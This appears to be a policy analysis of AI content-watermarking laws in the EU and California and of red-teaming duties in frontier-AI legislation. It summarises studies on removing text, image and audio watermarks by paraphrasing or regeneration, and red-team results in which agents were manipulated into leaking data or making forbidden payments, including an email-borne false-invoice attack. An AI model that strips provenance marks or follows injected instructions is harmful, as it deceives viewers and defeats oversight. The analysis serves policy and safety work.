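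With the announcement, OpenAI published detection rates, which are more useful to regulators than assurances would be. With a target false positive rate of 1%, the detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and about 95% of 400-token passages. It did substantially worse on mathematics. *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”* (樊, 2026), a report in a Chinese science newspaper, describes a test on 400-token texts in which the detector found 92% of the watermarks at first, 66% after the testers replaced a tenth of the words with synonyms, and 17% after they replaced a quarter.

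Editing also makes the remaining flags less reliable. Take again 10,000 texts, 200 of them AI-written, and suppose all 200 carry OpenAI's watermark. At a detection rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%, the detector flags 190 AI texts and 98 human ones, so about a third of its flags are wrong. If every AI user replaces a quarter of the words, the detector flags only 34 AI texts but still flags 98 human ones, so about three-quarters of its flags are wrong.

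The providers therefore have good reason to restrict their detectors. Anthropic offers its detector in private preview to groups such as regulators, fact-checkers, researchers and educational organisations, along with some businesses that must check their own output. OpenAI gives access to approved researchers and expert organisations case by case, citing the risk of missed watermarks and false positives. The code allows such limits on text detectors until they become reliable enough. The restriction protects people from careless accusations, but it also leaves ordinary readers unable to check whether a machine wrote an article.

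Wider access to detectors would also make false flags more likely. If a shared service ran one human text through 20 providers' detectors, each with a 1% false positive rate and independent errors, the chance of at least one false flag would be 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%. Delbianco and colleagues warn about such repeated testing and want a correction fixed in advance. A signpost that sent each text to a single detector would avoid the problem, if free-form text could carry such a signpost. Signatories have until 2 February 2027 to make detection interoperable.

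Open-source tools for removing the watermark from Claude's text appeared within hours of the watermark's rollout, according to InfoQ (2026). The speed shows that people wanted to remove it, but is little evidence of how well the tools work. *AI Is Watermarking Its Own Words*, by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, notes that the EU rules also require providers to forbid removal in their terms of service. Such a term binds only the provider's own customers and would be hard to enforce, since successful removal leaves no watermark to detect.

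### What independent tests found

Other researchers' tests of SynthID-Text produce figures that seem to contradict each other. In *ByteMark* (2026), researchers deleted 15% of the words from marked passages, or inserted random tokens amounting to 15% of the length. The detector still scored a random marked text above a random human one more than 99.8% of the time. The paper cautions that this does not guarantee a high detection rate at a threshold set on clean text. The simulation of miscalibrated detectors shows how large the difference between the two measures can be.

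Paraphrasing does more harm, but the amount varies widely. In *Vaporizer* (2026), the most effective paraphrasing program removed SynthID-Text's watermark in 14% of cases, and synonym replacement did so in 3% to 11%. But in WaterPark, a larger benchmark from 2025, the detection rate fell from 99.8% on clean text to 49.8% after moderate paraphrasing and 23.2% after translation. After one pass through ChatGPT, the detection rate was below 30% for all ten watermarking methods in the benchmark.

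The strength of the paraphraser probably explains much of the difference. A weak program changes some words and leaves long passages unchanged, while a capable language model may rewrite every sentence. In *VOW* (2026), which included the recent model GPT-5.6 Luna among its paraphrasers, none of the watermarks tested remained reliably detectable after paraphrasing. Language models are now cheap and widely available, so the harsher results are a better guide to deliberate evasion. The milder results are more relevant to someone who tidies a few sentences before sending a report.

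### Watermarks as evidence in court

In *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness*, Tamim and Khan (2026) ask whether a detected watermark could serve as evidence in court. They tested an open-source version of SynthID-Text and two green-list methods, one whose list depends on the preceding word and one whose list is fixed. They generated 30 watermarked texts with each method, had a small language model paraphrase them, and kept the paraphrases that stayed close in meaning.

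Even before paraphrasing, the detectors found the watermark in only 9 of 30 texts with changing green lists, 5 of 30 with a fixed green list, and 6 of 30 from SynthID-Text. When they found a watermark, paraphrasing removed it in all 141 green-list trials and in 58 of 59 SynthID-Text trials. The SynthID-Text detector also flagged 10 of 184 paraphrased human texts, or 5.4%.

Tamim and Khan compared these results with the five Daubert criteria, which US federal courts use to decide whether to admit scientific evidence. All three methods met the criteria of testability and peer-reviewed publication. They failed the criteria of a stable error rate and accepted forensic standards, and only partly met the criterion of general acceptance.

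The texts in this experiment were 50 tokens long, a quarter of the length at which the code requires a watermark. The green-list formula predicts failure at that length. A text with 65% green words has a *z* of only 2.1 at 50 tokens, and the detector required 4, which would take 40 green tokens. The number of trials also makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because the researchers paraphrased each text many times. All 59 SynthID-Text trials started from the six texts in which the detector had found a watermark. Tamim and Khan acknowledge that the texts were short and the samples small, and that they could not test Google's production system. Their figures are good evidence against relying on watermarks in very short texts, but weak evidence about essays or reports.

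Their courtroom scenario is even less convincing. In it, a defence lawyer paraphrases the disputed text and shows that the detector no longer finds a watermark, so the prosecution loses its evidence. But the original text still exists and still carries the watermark. The lawyer has shown that people can remove a watermark, which helps explain why a text without one may still come from an AI. This gives no reason to think the watermark in the original arose by chance.

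A long, unedited text could provide strong evidence that a watermark is present. If 65% of its 800 words were green, *z* would be 8.5, and chance would not be a serious explanation if the statistical assumptions hold. The court would still have to decide what the watermark proves, and a lower error rate would not settle that. The defendant might have written the text and asked Claude to translate it, or someone else might have altered a marked text before it reached the court.

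Tamim and Khan also argue that the AI Act and California's rules are based on the assumption that watermarks can produce evidence fit for court. This is not true of Article 50, which requires providers to make AI text detectable as far as is feasible and does not address whether a judge should accept the result. The danger is that schools, employers and courts will use the detectors for purposes they were never tested for under the law.

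### Is it enough to catch unedited text?

Defenders of the EU's approach can reply that much AI text circulates with little or no editing. A detector that finds 95% of unedited 400-token passages would catch a good deal of it, and removing a watermark takes some effort. Tamim and Khan accept that their courtroom standard may be the wrong one for tracking content or filtering it on a platform.

The reply is strongest when nobody needs a verdict on a particular text. Suppose a website's detector finds 80% of watermarked reviews, wrongly flags 1% of the others, and flags 9% of all reviews. The share of reviews that carry the watermark is then (0.09 − 0.01) / (0.80 − 0.01), or about 10%. But the site needs to know how much the reviews have been edited. If rewording has cut the detection rate to 40%, the same 9% of flags means that about 20% of the reviews came from a marked model. The estimate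 would also miss AI-written reviews under 200 tokens, because the code exempts texts that short.

The reply is much weaker for decisions about individuals. A text watermark mostly catches people who had no reason to hide their use of AI or did not know the watermark existed. Someone running a disinformation campaign can paraphrase everything automatically or use a model that adds no watermark. Delbianco and colleagues point out that single messages, reviews and short answers are the texts most likely to be in dispute. These texts also contain the least evidence for a detector to use.

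Lawmakers were still right to include text in Article 50. Providers can meet the duty at little expense, it does not seem to harm the quality of the writing, and it has already led OpenAI, after long hesitation, to release a text watermark and publish how often detection fails. Lawmakers also qualified the duty with the feasibility clause, so they did not treat the technique as fully solved. But they did not set a required level of detection or protect people accused because of a flag. The AI Office, the Commission body that oversees the code, will review it at least every two years, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. It could use that review to require every provider to publish detection rates by text length and amount of editing, as OpenAI has begun to do, and to require detectors to report "inconclusive" when the evidence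 is weak.

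## Marking AI-made images, audio and video under California law

The California AI Transparency Act covers images, audio and video, but not text. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) notes that these media have far more room for a watermark than prose does. An image 1,024 pixels square contains about three million colour values, and software can change most of them slightly without any visible effect. It can spread each bit of a 256-bit watermark over about 12,000 values, so a bit may still be readable after an edit corrupts many of them.

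The California legislature passed the Act in 2024 as SB 942. In 2025, the legislature added duties for platforms and camera makers through AB 853, and in September 2026 it rewrote much of the Act through SB 1000.

### The law that took effect in August 2026

In its original form, California's *AI Transparency Act* (2024), part of the state's Business and Professions Code, applied to providers whose publicly available systems had more than a million monthly visitors or users. These providers had to offer users the option of a visible mark and put a hidden mark in every image, video or sound recording their systems created. The hidden mark had to convey the provider's name, the system's name and version, the time of creation and a unique identifier, either directly or through a link to a permanent web page. It also had to be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", to the extent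 technically feasible. Providers had to give the public a free tool that could detect it.

The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. A provider with one violation a day for a year would owe about $1.8 million, which is a lot for a start-up but trivial for Google.

AB 853 moved the start date from 1 January to 2 August 2026, when Article 50 of the EU's AI Act also took effect. It also extended the law to companies that handle content after its creation. From 1 January 2027, platforms with more than two million monthly users must check content for provenance data that follows a widely adopted specification, and let users inspect any they find. As far as is technically feasible, they may not knowingly strip this data. Sites that host downloadable models may not knowingly offer one that adds no hidden mark. From 2028, new cameras, phones and voice recorders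 must, as far as is feasible, embed information about the device in what they record by default.

Senator Josh Becker, who wrote SB 942, told KQED that from 2 August anyone would be able to put a file into a verifier and determine whether it was AI-generated. A verifier can confirm that a file carries a mark, but if it finds none, the file may be genuine, or it may be AI-generated and have lost its mark or never had one. Becker's press release, *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), states that provenance information "remains attached as it is shared online", but also acknowledges that transparency alone cannot prevent election misinformation and that the technology still has to mature.

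Becker knew more about the limits than the interview suggests. Months earlier, *California AI Transparency Act* (2026), an analysis of SB 1000 by the Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee, quoted Becker as saying that some marking methods "aren't yet robust enough to withstand adversarial exploitation", or even file compression. So the law's main sponsor did not regard the technique as solved, although a voter who heard only the public claims might well have thought it was.

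### What SB 1000 changed

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1000 on 30 September 2026, and it took effect immediately. It removed the million-user threshold, so the law now covers anyone who produces a generative system that is publicly accessible in California. According to the Senate committee's analysis, legislators wanted to reach people who download open-source systems and modify them. The hidden mark must now also go on content that an AI system has altered, and it must be hard to tamper with as well as hard to remove. SB 1000 also narrowed an exemption for entertainment products to video games, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026).

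The new text requires less than SB 942 in one respect. Under SB 942, the provider's tool had to be able to detect the mark without exception, and the feasibility clause limited only what the mark had to convey and how hard it had to be to remove. The final text, which CalMatters reproduces, puts the words "to the extent it is technically feasible" at the start of the whole duty. Under that wording, a provider could plead technical limits even if its own tool failed to read its own marks.

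SB 1000 also exempts eight "minor modifications" from marking, including cropping, resizing, changes of colour and conversion to another file format. If someone uses an AI system only to brighten or crop a photograph, the provider does not have to mark the result. Engineers use much the same list to test watermarks, so a reader could easily mistake the exemption for a robustness standard. No provision requires a mark to survive these edits. The legislative findings mention information that is "resilient to common transformations", but findings impose no duty.

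SB 1000 also dropped the optional visible mark. The Senate committee reported concerns that such labels would be easy to fake and could confuse people, and Becker argued that they lead viewers to assume unlabelled content is authentic. ForensicVB, a company that supported the bill, cited reports that offenders label real images of child abuse as AI-generated in the hope that investigators will turn to other cases first. The California Initiative for Technology & Democracy objected that a visible label is the quickest way for an ordinary person to learn where content came from, and noted that Washington State had kept the requirement in a similar law.

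Both sides have a point, but the change makes the law depend much more on platforms and detection tools. Viewers can read a visible label unaided, whereas they learn nothing from a hidden mark until a platform displays it or they become suspicious and upload the file to the right tool.

### Signed metadata and watermarks

Engineers have two main ways to hide a mark. The first is signed provenance metadata, usually in the format of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. Software computes a hash, a short string of characters that depends on the whole file. It puts the hash in a block of data with facts such as the name of the AI system, then signs the block with the provider's secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can recompute the hash and check the signature. The check fails if someone has changed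 the picture or the facts.

A C2PA signature is practically impossible to forge while the key stays secret, but it is easily lost. The signed block is stored in the file beside the picture, so a screenshot produces a new file without it. Many platforms also discard metadata on upload to save space or protect privacy, according to *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Image and Video Content* (Fritz, 2026), a study the European Commission ordered for its code of practice. A C2PA block often exceeds 10 kilobytes and can be larger than a small picture.

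A valid C2PA signature can accompany a false statement, because C2PA does not require anyone to verify the facts before signing them. Fritz adds that the specification accepts signatures from expired or revoked certificates.

A watermark is part of the picture or sound itself. In many recent systems, one neural network adds a faint pattern and another learns to find it after simulated compression, cropping and similar changes. Other systems alter the image generator, or the random noise it starts from, so every finished picture already contains the pattern. VideoSeal, an open system from Meta, marks one frame out of every few and copies the pattern to the frames in between.

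A watermark can survive a screenshot because the pattern is in the pixels. But, as with text, it cannot show that the file is unaltered, and it can mislead people about genuine content. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California AI Transparency Act* (2026), an analysis of SB 1000 for a June hearing, warns that someone could run a real photograph through an AI system and get it back with only a watermark added. A politician could then use the watermarked copy to dismiss the real photograph as fake. The analysis also calls watermarking a technology "in its infancy" and says that screenshots and compression strip watermarks relatively easily. This last claim is true of older and simpler methods but too pessimistic about the best current image watermarks.

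Using both techniques helps because different events destroy them. If metadata survives on 30% of shared files and a watermark on 90%, independently of each other, at least one mark survives on 1 − 0.7 × 0.1, or 93%, of the files. The metadata adds only three percentage points in this example, but it also supplies details and protection against forgery for the files that keep it.

California does not clearly require both signed metadata and a watermark. SB 1000 calls for one hidden disclosure that is extraordinarily difficult to remove and complies or works with widely recognised industry standards. Signed metadata follows such a standard but is easy to remove, while a company's private watermark may be hard to remove but follows no common standard. Neither meets the whole description alone. The European code avoids this problem by calling for both.

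From January 2027, platforms need to look only for data that follows a widely adopted specification from a standards body. A social network could apparently comply by reading C2PA metadata and ignoring any watermark that does not follow such a specification, even though the metadata is more likely to be missing.

### How the marks withstand ordinary edits

In the experiment by Nemecek and colleagues, edited images and videos mostly kept their watermarks, while edited text and audio mostly lost them. The text watermark was Google's SynthID-Text, and the others were from Meta: AudioSeal for audio, PixelSeal for images and VideoSeal for video. The table gives the results for each edit.

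| Medium | Originals detected | First edit | Second edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 4 of 5 | Paraphrase: 0 of 5 | Summary: 0 of 5 |
| Audio | 5 of 5 | Changed speed: 0 of 5 | Added noise: 1 of 5 |
| Images | 5 of 5 | JPEG compression: 5 of 5 | Added noise: 5 of 5 |
| Video | 5 of 5 | Changed speed: 5 of 5 | Added noise: 4 of 5 |

The image and video results would hold under a stricter detection threshold. Each watermark contained 256 bits, and the score is the share of bits that the detector reads correctly. On an unmarked file, the detector would match about 128 bits by chance, with a standard deviation of 8 (√(256 × 0.5 × 0.5)). Nemecek and colleagues set the threshold at 57.8%, or 148 bits, the lowest score that fewer than 1% of unmarked files would reach by chance. JPEG compression left every image score at 96.5% or higher, and noise lowered them to between 61% and 74%. Cutting the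 false positive rate to 0.1% would raise the threshold to about 60%, and the 19 edited images and videos that passed would still pass.

Detecting a watermark is easier than reading it, however, and California requires the mark to convey a unique identifier. In the noisiest image, the detector read 61.3% of the bits correctly, so 99 of the 256 were wrong. Information theory limits how much a message with that many errors can carry. If *p* is the share of wrong bits, the most that 256 bits can deliver is roughly

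256 × [1 + *p* log₂ *p* + (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)].

With *p* at 0.387, this comes to between nine and ten bits, enough to distinguish fewer than a thousand items. A tool could still detect that the picture came from a particular provider, but it could not recover an identifier unique among billions of pictures. A viewer could use the mark to check whether the picture was AI-made, but the mark would not meet part of the statutory description.

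Audio did far worse. All five original clips scored 1.00 on AudioSeal's scale, where detection requires 0.5, but none scored above 0.012 after a change of speed. This is probably because a faster video keeps much the same frames, each with its pattern intact, while a faster recording has a different waveform. The weakness matters in practice because people often change the speed of speech and music without intending to remove a watermark.

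The test supports only limited conclusions. With five samples, a perfect score is consistent with a true detection rate as low as 55%, and a score of zero is consistent with a true rate as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. The images and videos came from open models because no commercial image or video watermark has publicly available detection scores. Nobody in the experiment tried to remove a watermark.

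Google's own results for images support the same conclusion. In *SynthID-Image*, Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025) describe a watermark that Google had by then added to more than ten billion images and video frames. They report that SynthID-O, a variant that Google supplies to partners, withstood common edits better than other published methods. That result is not for the version in Google's own services, so it is good evidence that a company can build a watermark that survives common edits, but weaker evidence about any particular product.

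During the hearings on AB 853, industry groups warned legislators that provenance data "may degrade or be lost for benign technical reasons", such as compression. The warning applies strongly to metadata and audio, and much less to recent image watermarks.

### What happens when someone wants the mark gone

Fritz finds "no clear winner" among image and video watermarks and expects designers and attackers to keep competing. Attackers may want to remove a watermark, forge one, or extract the secret key, which would let them remove and forge watermarks at will. The mildest ways to remove a watermark are adding noise and cropping. The most serious is having a second AI system recreate the picture, which can discard the hidden pattern while keeping what viewers see. Fritz finds it hard to imagine a watermark that could fully withstand this, and warns that people with little skill may soon have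 such tools.

In 2024, a contest called "Erasing the Invisible" at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, challenged teams to remove watermarks from images without spoiling the pictures. The teams knew which kind of watermark they faced in only one of the two tracks. The winners, Shamshad and colleagues, reported removing 95.7% of the watermarks with negligible loss of quality. They were experts attacking research systems, so we can't infer from this figure how often an ordinary user would succeed against a commercial product. But the result shows that good image watermarks are not, in general, "extraordinarily difficult" for a capable opponent to remove.

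Evidence about Google's deployed system is more disputed. In 2025, researchers at the University of Waterloo reported that their tool, UnMarker, removed the SynthID watermark from about 79% of test images, and Google rejected the figure. Outsiders could not easily settle the dispute, because at the time Google offered its verification service only to trusted testers. Even if the true rate were half as high, someone trying to avoid detection could run the tool on several images and publish one that had lost its watermark.

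California law requires free public access to a detection tool so that viewers can check a file, but someone who has tampered with a file can use the same tool to see whether the watermark is gone. Nemecek and colleagues warn that repeated queries also help attackers learn a detector's limits. They propose rate limits for the public and fuller access for accredited auditors. SB 1000 permits reasonable limits to prevent malicious use, so a provider could adopt this plan without breaking the law.

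Audio watermarks that fail after a small change of speed would be even easier to remove deliberately. There is little evidence on video watermarks. Fritz notes that researchers designed most of them to protect copyright and tested them on short clips, and that heavy compression combined with geometric changes still defeats many of them. An evader can work on many frames of a video, but the detector can also check each frame for a surviving pattern.

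*California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists a ban on deleting digital watermarks among the measures Newsom signed with SB 1000. The ban may deter businesses that want to stay within the law, but it will do little to stop an anonymous scammer.

### From the generator to the viewer

A robust watermark is useful only if the image generator adds it and someone later checks for it. In 2025, Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig examined 50 widely used AI image generators and found that only 38% marked their output adequately. Neither the Californian nor the European marking duty applied yet, so the share has probably risen since. Marking has spread among the largest providers. According to *Dream machine* (2026), SynthID had marked more than 100 billion items by May 2026, and OpenAI, the voice company ElevenLabs and the Korean company Kakao had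 adopted it.

Platforms often failed to label AI-made content, even when the generator had marked it. In October 2025, The Washington Post uploaded an AI-made video with C2PA metadata to eight social platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was not real, and it put the notice in the description, where few would look. The same month, Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, reported that it had published 516 AI-made posts on major platforms, which had correctly labelled only about 30% of them.

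These audits measured voluntary labelling, so they cannot show how platforms will behave under a legal duty. But they suggest the duty is worth having. A platform that can read C2PA metadata but discards it is either unwilling to use it or has other priorities, and a law can change that more easily than it can fix a weak watermark.

Losses at each stage multiply. Suppose that 70% of the AI images on a platform come from generators that mark their output, that 90% of those marks survive, and that the platform reads and displays 80% of the surviving marks. Viewers would then see a notice on 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.8, or about half, of the AI images. A watermark that always survived would raise that share only from 50% to 56%. Displaying every surviving mark would raise it to 63%, and having every generator add marks would raise it to 72%.

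Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, make that last improvement hard to achieve. In many of them, the watermark is a separate step that a user can switch off. One method, Stable Signature, tries to build the watermark into the model itself by retraining the part of an image generator that produces the final picture, so that every picture carries the same pattern. This makes the watermark harder to omit by accident, but anyone with the model can still retrain or replace that part.

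SB 1000 tries to address modified models by placing duties on several parties. If a provider learns that an identifiable licensee has disabled the marks, it has 72 hours to end the licence or notify the licensee. A notified licensee then has 96 hours to repair the system or stop using it. The provider does not have to look for violations. From 2027, hosting sites must not knowingly distribute models that add no mark. The Act no longer has a user threshold, so a small business that offers a modified model to the public is now directly subject to it.

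These rules should remove some unmarked generators from prominent websites. They do not apply to a person who alters a model at home for private use, because that system is not publicly accessible, and they cannot remove copies that people have already downloaded. The Assembly committee reports that open-source models have made it cheaper and easier to create sexual images of real people, so some of the content that most worries legislators comes from the systems they are least able to control.

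If a file has no mark, the only technical option left is a detector that looks for traces of AI generation. Fritz considers such detectors necessary for enforcement but unreliable on their own. Their accuracy drops when the generating method changes, and a false positive can discredit a genuine recording.

### What holds in each medium

| Situation | Signed metadata | Image watermark | Video watermark | Audio watermark |
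|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched file | Reliable if the signer is honest | Reliable | Reliable | Reliable |
| Ordinary edits and sharing | Often lost | Usually survives | Usually survives; combined edits are a risk | Often fails |
| Deliberate evasion | Easy to remove, very hard to forge | Skilled attackers usually succeed | Little evidence that it holds | Unlikely to hold |
| User has switched marking off | No mark | No mark | No mark | No mark |

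California's phrase "extraordinarily difficult to remove" reasonably describes a good image watermark if the people handling the file don't care whether it is there. It is inaccurate for signed metadata and, on present evidence, for audio watermarks. The feasibility clause also makes the phrase hard to enforce. To win a case over a weak watermark, the Attorney General would have to show that a stronger one was feasible. Without an agreed set of edits to test against and a required detection rate, the provider could defend itself by citing whichever tests its watermark passes.

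## Red-teaming in laws on the most capable models

Laws on the most capable AI models have a similar gap. They rely on testers to find out whether a model could attack a computer network, escape its developer's control or help someone build a weapon. But they do not say which attacks a model must withstand or how often it may fail.

Companies have long employed people to break into their own networks and find weaknesses before criminals do. In AI, "red-teaming" has grown to cover any programme that lets people try prompts and see which produce bad output, according to Axios' *What Biden's plan to rely on ethical hacking for AI safety leaves out* (2023). By 2023, policymakers and industry leaders were already treating it as the standard way to find flaws in AI. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), Feffer, Sinha and colleagues found that exercises differed in their purpose, what they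 tested, who did the testing and what happened to the results. They thought the practice valuable, but warned that presenting it as a cure for every risk came close to "security theater".

Only one of the four main legal texts, the EU's AI Act, clearly requires adversarial testing. The revoked 2023 executive order required companies to report test results, while California and New York require them to publish summaries of their risk assessments. None of the four sets a pass mark or qualifications for testers.

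### What each text requires

The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) defined AI red-teaming as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". Under the order, red teams would "most often" use adversarial methods but did not have to. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law pointed out that this definition is broader than the usual one in computer security, which centres on imitating an attacker. The order's definition covers both a biologist who spends a month trying to extract weapons advice and an employee who checks a chatbot for discriminatory answers.

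The order initially covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. Their developers had to give the government the results of red-team tests based on guidance from NIST. Until NIST had written that guidance, developers had to report results only if they had run tests on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, self-replication or the use of software or tools to influence real or virtual events. President Trump rescinded the order in 2025, but NIST's glossary entry for "artificial intelligence red-teaming" still uses the first sentence of the order's definition.

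The EU AI Act's *Article 55* goes further. Since August 2025, it has required providers to evaluate general-purpose models with "systemic risk", including by conducting and documenting adversarial testing to identify and reduce those risks. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold, as DLA Piper notes. *Recital 114* allows either internal or independent external testing, as appropriate, so a provider can use its own staff. *Article 55* sets no limit on the risk that may remain after testing.

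Much of the missing detail is in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* (2025), a separate document from the code on marking AI content. It is voluntary, but CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers its safety chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test their models. Signatories must use outside evaluators with relevant technical expertise, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025). A company is exempt if its model is already proven to be as safe as a comparable one, or if it cannot find suitable evaluators after reasonable efforts. Under the first exemption, a fault that testers missed in one model could also go unnoticed in the next. The code also leaves each company to define how much risk is acceptable.

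California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, mainly requires disclosure. *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a large developer to publish a framework describing how it assesses catastrophic risks and how it uses third parties to do so. With each new model, the developer must also publish summaries of its assessments, their results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It may lawfully report that none did. The developer must comply with its own framework, so a promise to red-team becomes enforceable once made, which gives cautious developers a reason to promise little.

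Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) criticises the law for lacking a robust requirement for independent verification. An earlier version of the bill would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, according to CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). These would have checked only whether a developer had followed its own safety protocol, so a company could have passed with a poor set of tests if it carried them out as planned.

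New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Davis Polk (2026). The transparency section in the New York State Senate's *S. 8828* (2026) follows SB 53 almost word for word. The 2025 Senate bill would have made developers keep test records detailed enough for third parties to repeat the tests. The new section requires only published summaries, so readers may be unable to tell how many attempts a reassuring result is based on. The final Act also omits the third-party audit included in earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

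Some legislators have since returned to outside checks. Illinois's SB 315 requires yearly independent audits of developers' safety practices, Edinger (2026) reported in *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight* when the bill passed. The governor signed it in July 2026. The New York State Senate's *S. 10373* (2026), introduced in May, would add yearly verification to the RAISE Act and require the state to accredit the verifiers from 2029. The verifiers would check whether a developer had followed its framework, which is different from attacking the model.

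### The dispute over unlicensed evaluators

In June 2026 Anthropic called on Congress to require independent safety tests of the most powerful models, according to Quartz (2026). In October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that the company had been circulating. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that the draft would require outside evaluation but sets no standards or licensing requirements for evaluators, who could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the legal think tank LawAI predicted that auditors would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

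The draft would require evaluators to register with the Commerce Department and report an imminent risk within 72 hours, and it would bar developers from making evaluators' pay depend on the result (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). These rules would prevent outright bribery, but a developer could still hire a more lenient evaluator the following year.

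Critics prefer the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July. Under the bill, an organisation would need a federal licence to assess the largest developers. It would have to submit its methods and its staff's technical qualifications, and show that it was independent of the AI industry. It could lose the licence if a model it had verified turned out to be unacceptably risky, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. Evaluators would therefore have a strong reason to report faults, though perhaps also to list every conceivable one as a precaution.

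The FRONTIER Act also comes closest to setting a pass mark. It treats risk reduction as acceptable when a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risks, taking into account how likely and how large each is. This standard can guide a decision, but testers can't measure directly whether a model meets it, because that requires estimating the probability of a disaster that has never happened.

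Strict licensing faces reasonable objections: few people are qualified to do this work, and researchers still disagree about methods, so an early standard could entrench bad ones. The FRONTIER Act allows for this by letting the government revoke a licence when an evaluator's methods become obsolete. According to Hashim, Anthropic's draft would never allow the Commerce Department to set standards for evaluators. Uncertainty about today's methods is a poor reason to rule out better standards later. Anthropic has promised to rewrite the draft's wording on state laws and has suggested that future proposals will address some of the other criticisms.

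| Text | Testing | Reporting | Pass mark | Tester qualifications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (rescinded) | No clear duty to test | Results to the government | None | None |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Adversarial testing required | Developer must document tests | None | None |
| EU general-purpose code (voluntary) | Required, usually with outside evaluators | Reports to the AI Office | Each company sets its own | Relevant technical expertise |
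| California SB 53 | Developer chooses how to assess risk | Public summaries | None | None |
| New York RAISE Act | Developer chooses how to assess risk | Public summaries | None | None |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Licensed assessment of the largest developers | Assessment reports to the government | Benefits must outweigh catastrophic risk | Reviewed before licensing |
| Anthropic's draft bill | Outside evaluation | Imminent risks within 72 hours | None | Evaluators certify themselves |

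### How a red-team exercise works

Suppose a company plans to release an assistant that reads customers' email and pays their bills. The company must first decide which threat to test. Customers might ask the assistant for illegal advice, or a criminal might send an email that tricks it into paying a false invoice. A team that tests only for illegal advice could report a clean result even if criminals can easily use the assistant to steal from customers.

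The company then needs testers. Its own engineers know the system well, but they may share the assumptions that caused a fault. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, sees the use of different methods as a benefit of outside assessment. Testers also need expertise in the subject, because someone who is good at tricking chatbots may not know whether an answer about virology is dangerous. Under the EU's general-purpose code, testing must match the abilities of the people likely to misuse the model, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). A company that expects attacks by professional criminals cannot meet that requirement with a few hours of testing by inexperienced staff.

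Testers who use the finished product learn how well the model and its safeguards work together. To learn what the model can do if those safeguards fail, they can test a version with few safeguards. The code provides for outside evaluators to have such a version and to see some of the model's internal workings. If a company offers only the public chat window, a filter may block the testers and produce a clean result even though the model still has a dangerous ability.

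Whether red-teaming finds a weakness can depend on how long it lasts. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, compares two models released six months apart. The institute's experts needed about 10 minutes to find a general way past the first model's safeguards against biological misuse, and more than seven hours for the second. In a five-hour exercise, they would have got past the first model's safeguards but not the second's, although both models were vulnerable. The institute reported finding such weaknesses in every system it had tested.

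Next, the company must decide what counts as a failure. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) describes a large public competition in 2025 that shows how much depends on this choice. Participants attacked 22 AI agents, systems that can take actions as well as answer questions, in 44 realistic scenarios. They tried to make the agents break their rules, for instance by revealing private data or making forbidden payments. More than 60,000 of the 1.8 million attempts succeeded.

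That is about one attempt in thirty, so a company could truthfully report that its agents resisted about 97% of attacks. But an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt independently had a one-in-thirty chance, the chance of at least one success would be 29% after 10 attempts and 97% after 100. Zou and colleagues then turned successful attacks into a benchmark and found that nearly all the agents they tested broke most of the rules within 10 to 100 attempts. The agents date from early 2025, so these rates may not apply to current ones, but the difference between scoring single attempts and scoring repeated attempts still applies.

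Finally, the company fixes the faults and tests again. If the testers repeat only their old attacks, they learn whether the developers blocked those attacks but little about close variants. A useful retest includes new attacks, preferably from people who did not see the fix. It should also include ordinary requests, because a company can easily make attacks on a payment assistant fail by having it refuse every payment.

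Comparing the faults found by two red teams working separately can give a rough estimate of how many both missed. Suppose one team finds 20 faults, another finds 15, and five appear on both lists. The first team found a third of the second team's faults. If it also found about a third of all faults, there are about 60 in total. Together the teams found 30 different faults, so about 30 remain. The true number is probably higher, because both teams are likely to find the same easy faults. None of the laws compared here requires developers to publish how much their red teams' findings overlap.

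### What a clean result proves

If a model fails in a share *p* of cases, the chance that it passes *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*.

If a model completes 1,000 trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 0.3%. A model with a higher failure rate would fail at least once in more than 95% of such tests. But a rate of 0.3% would still mean about 3,000 failures in a million uses. Lowering the bound to one in a million would require about three million trials without a failure.

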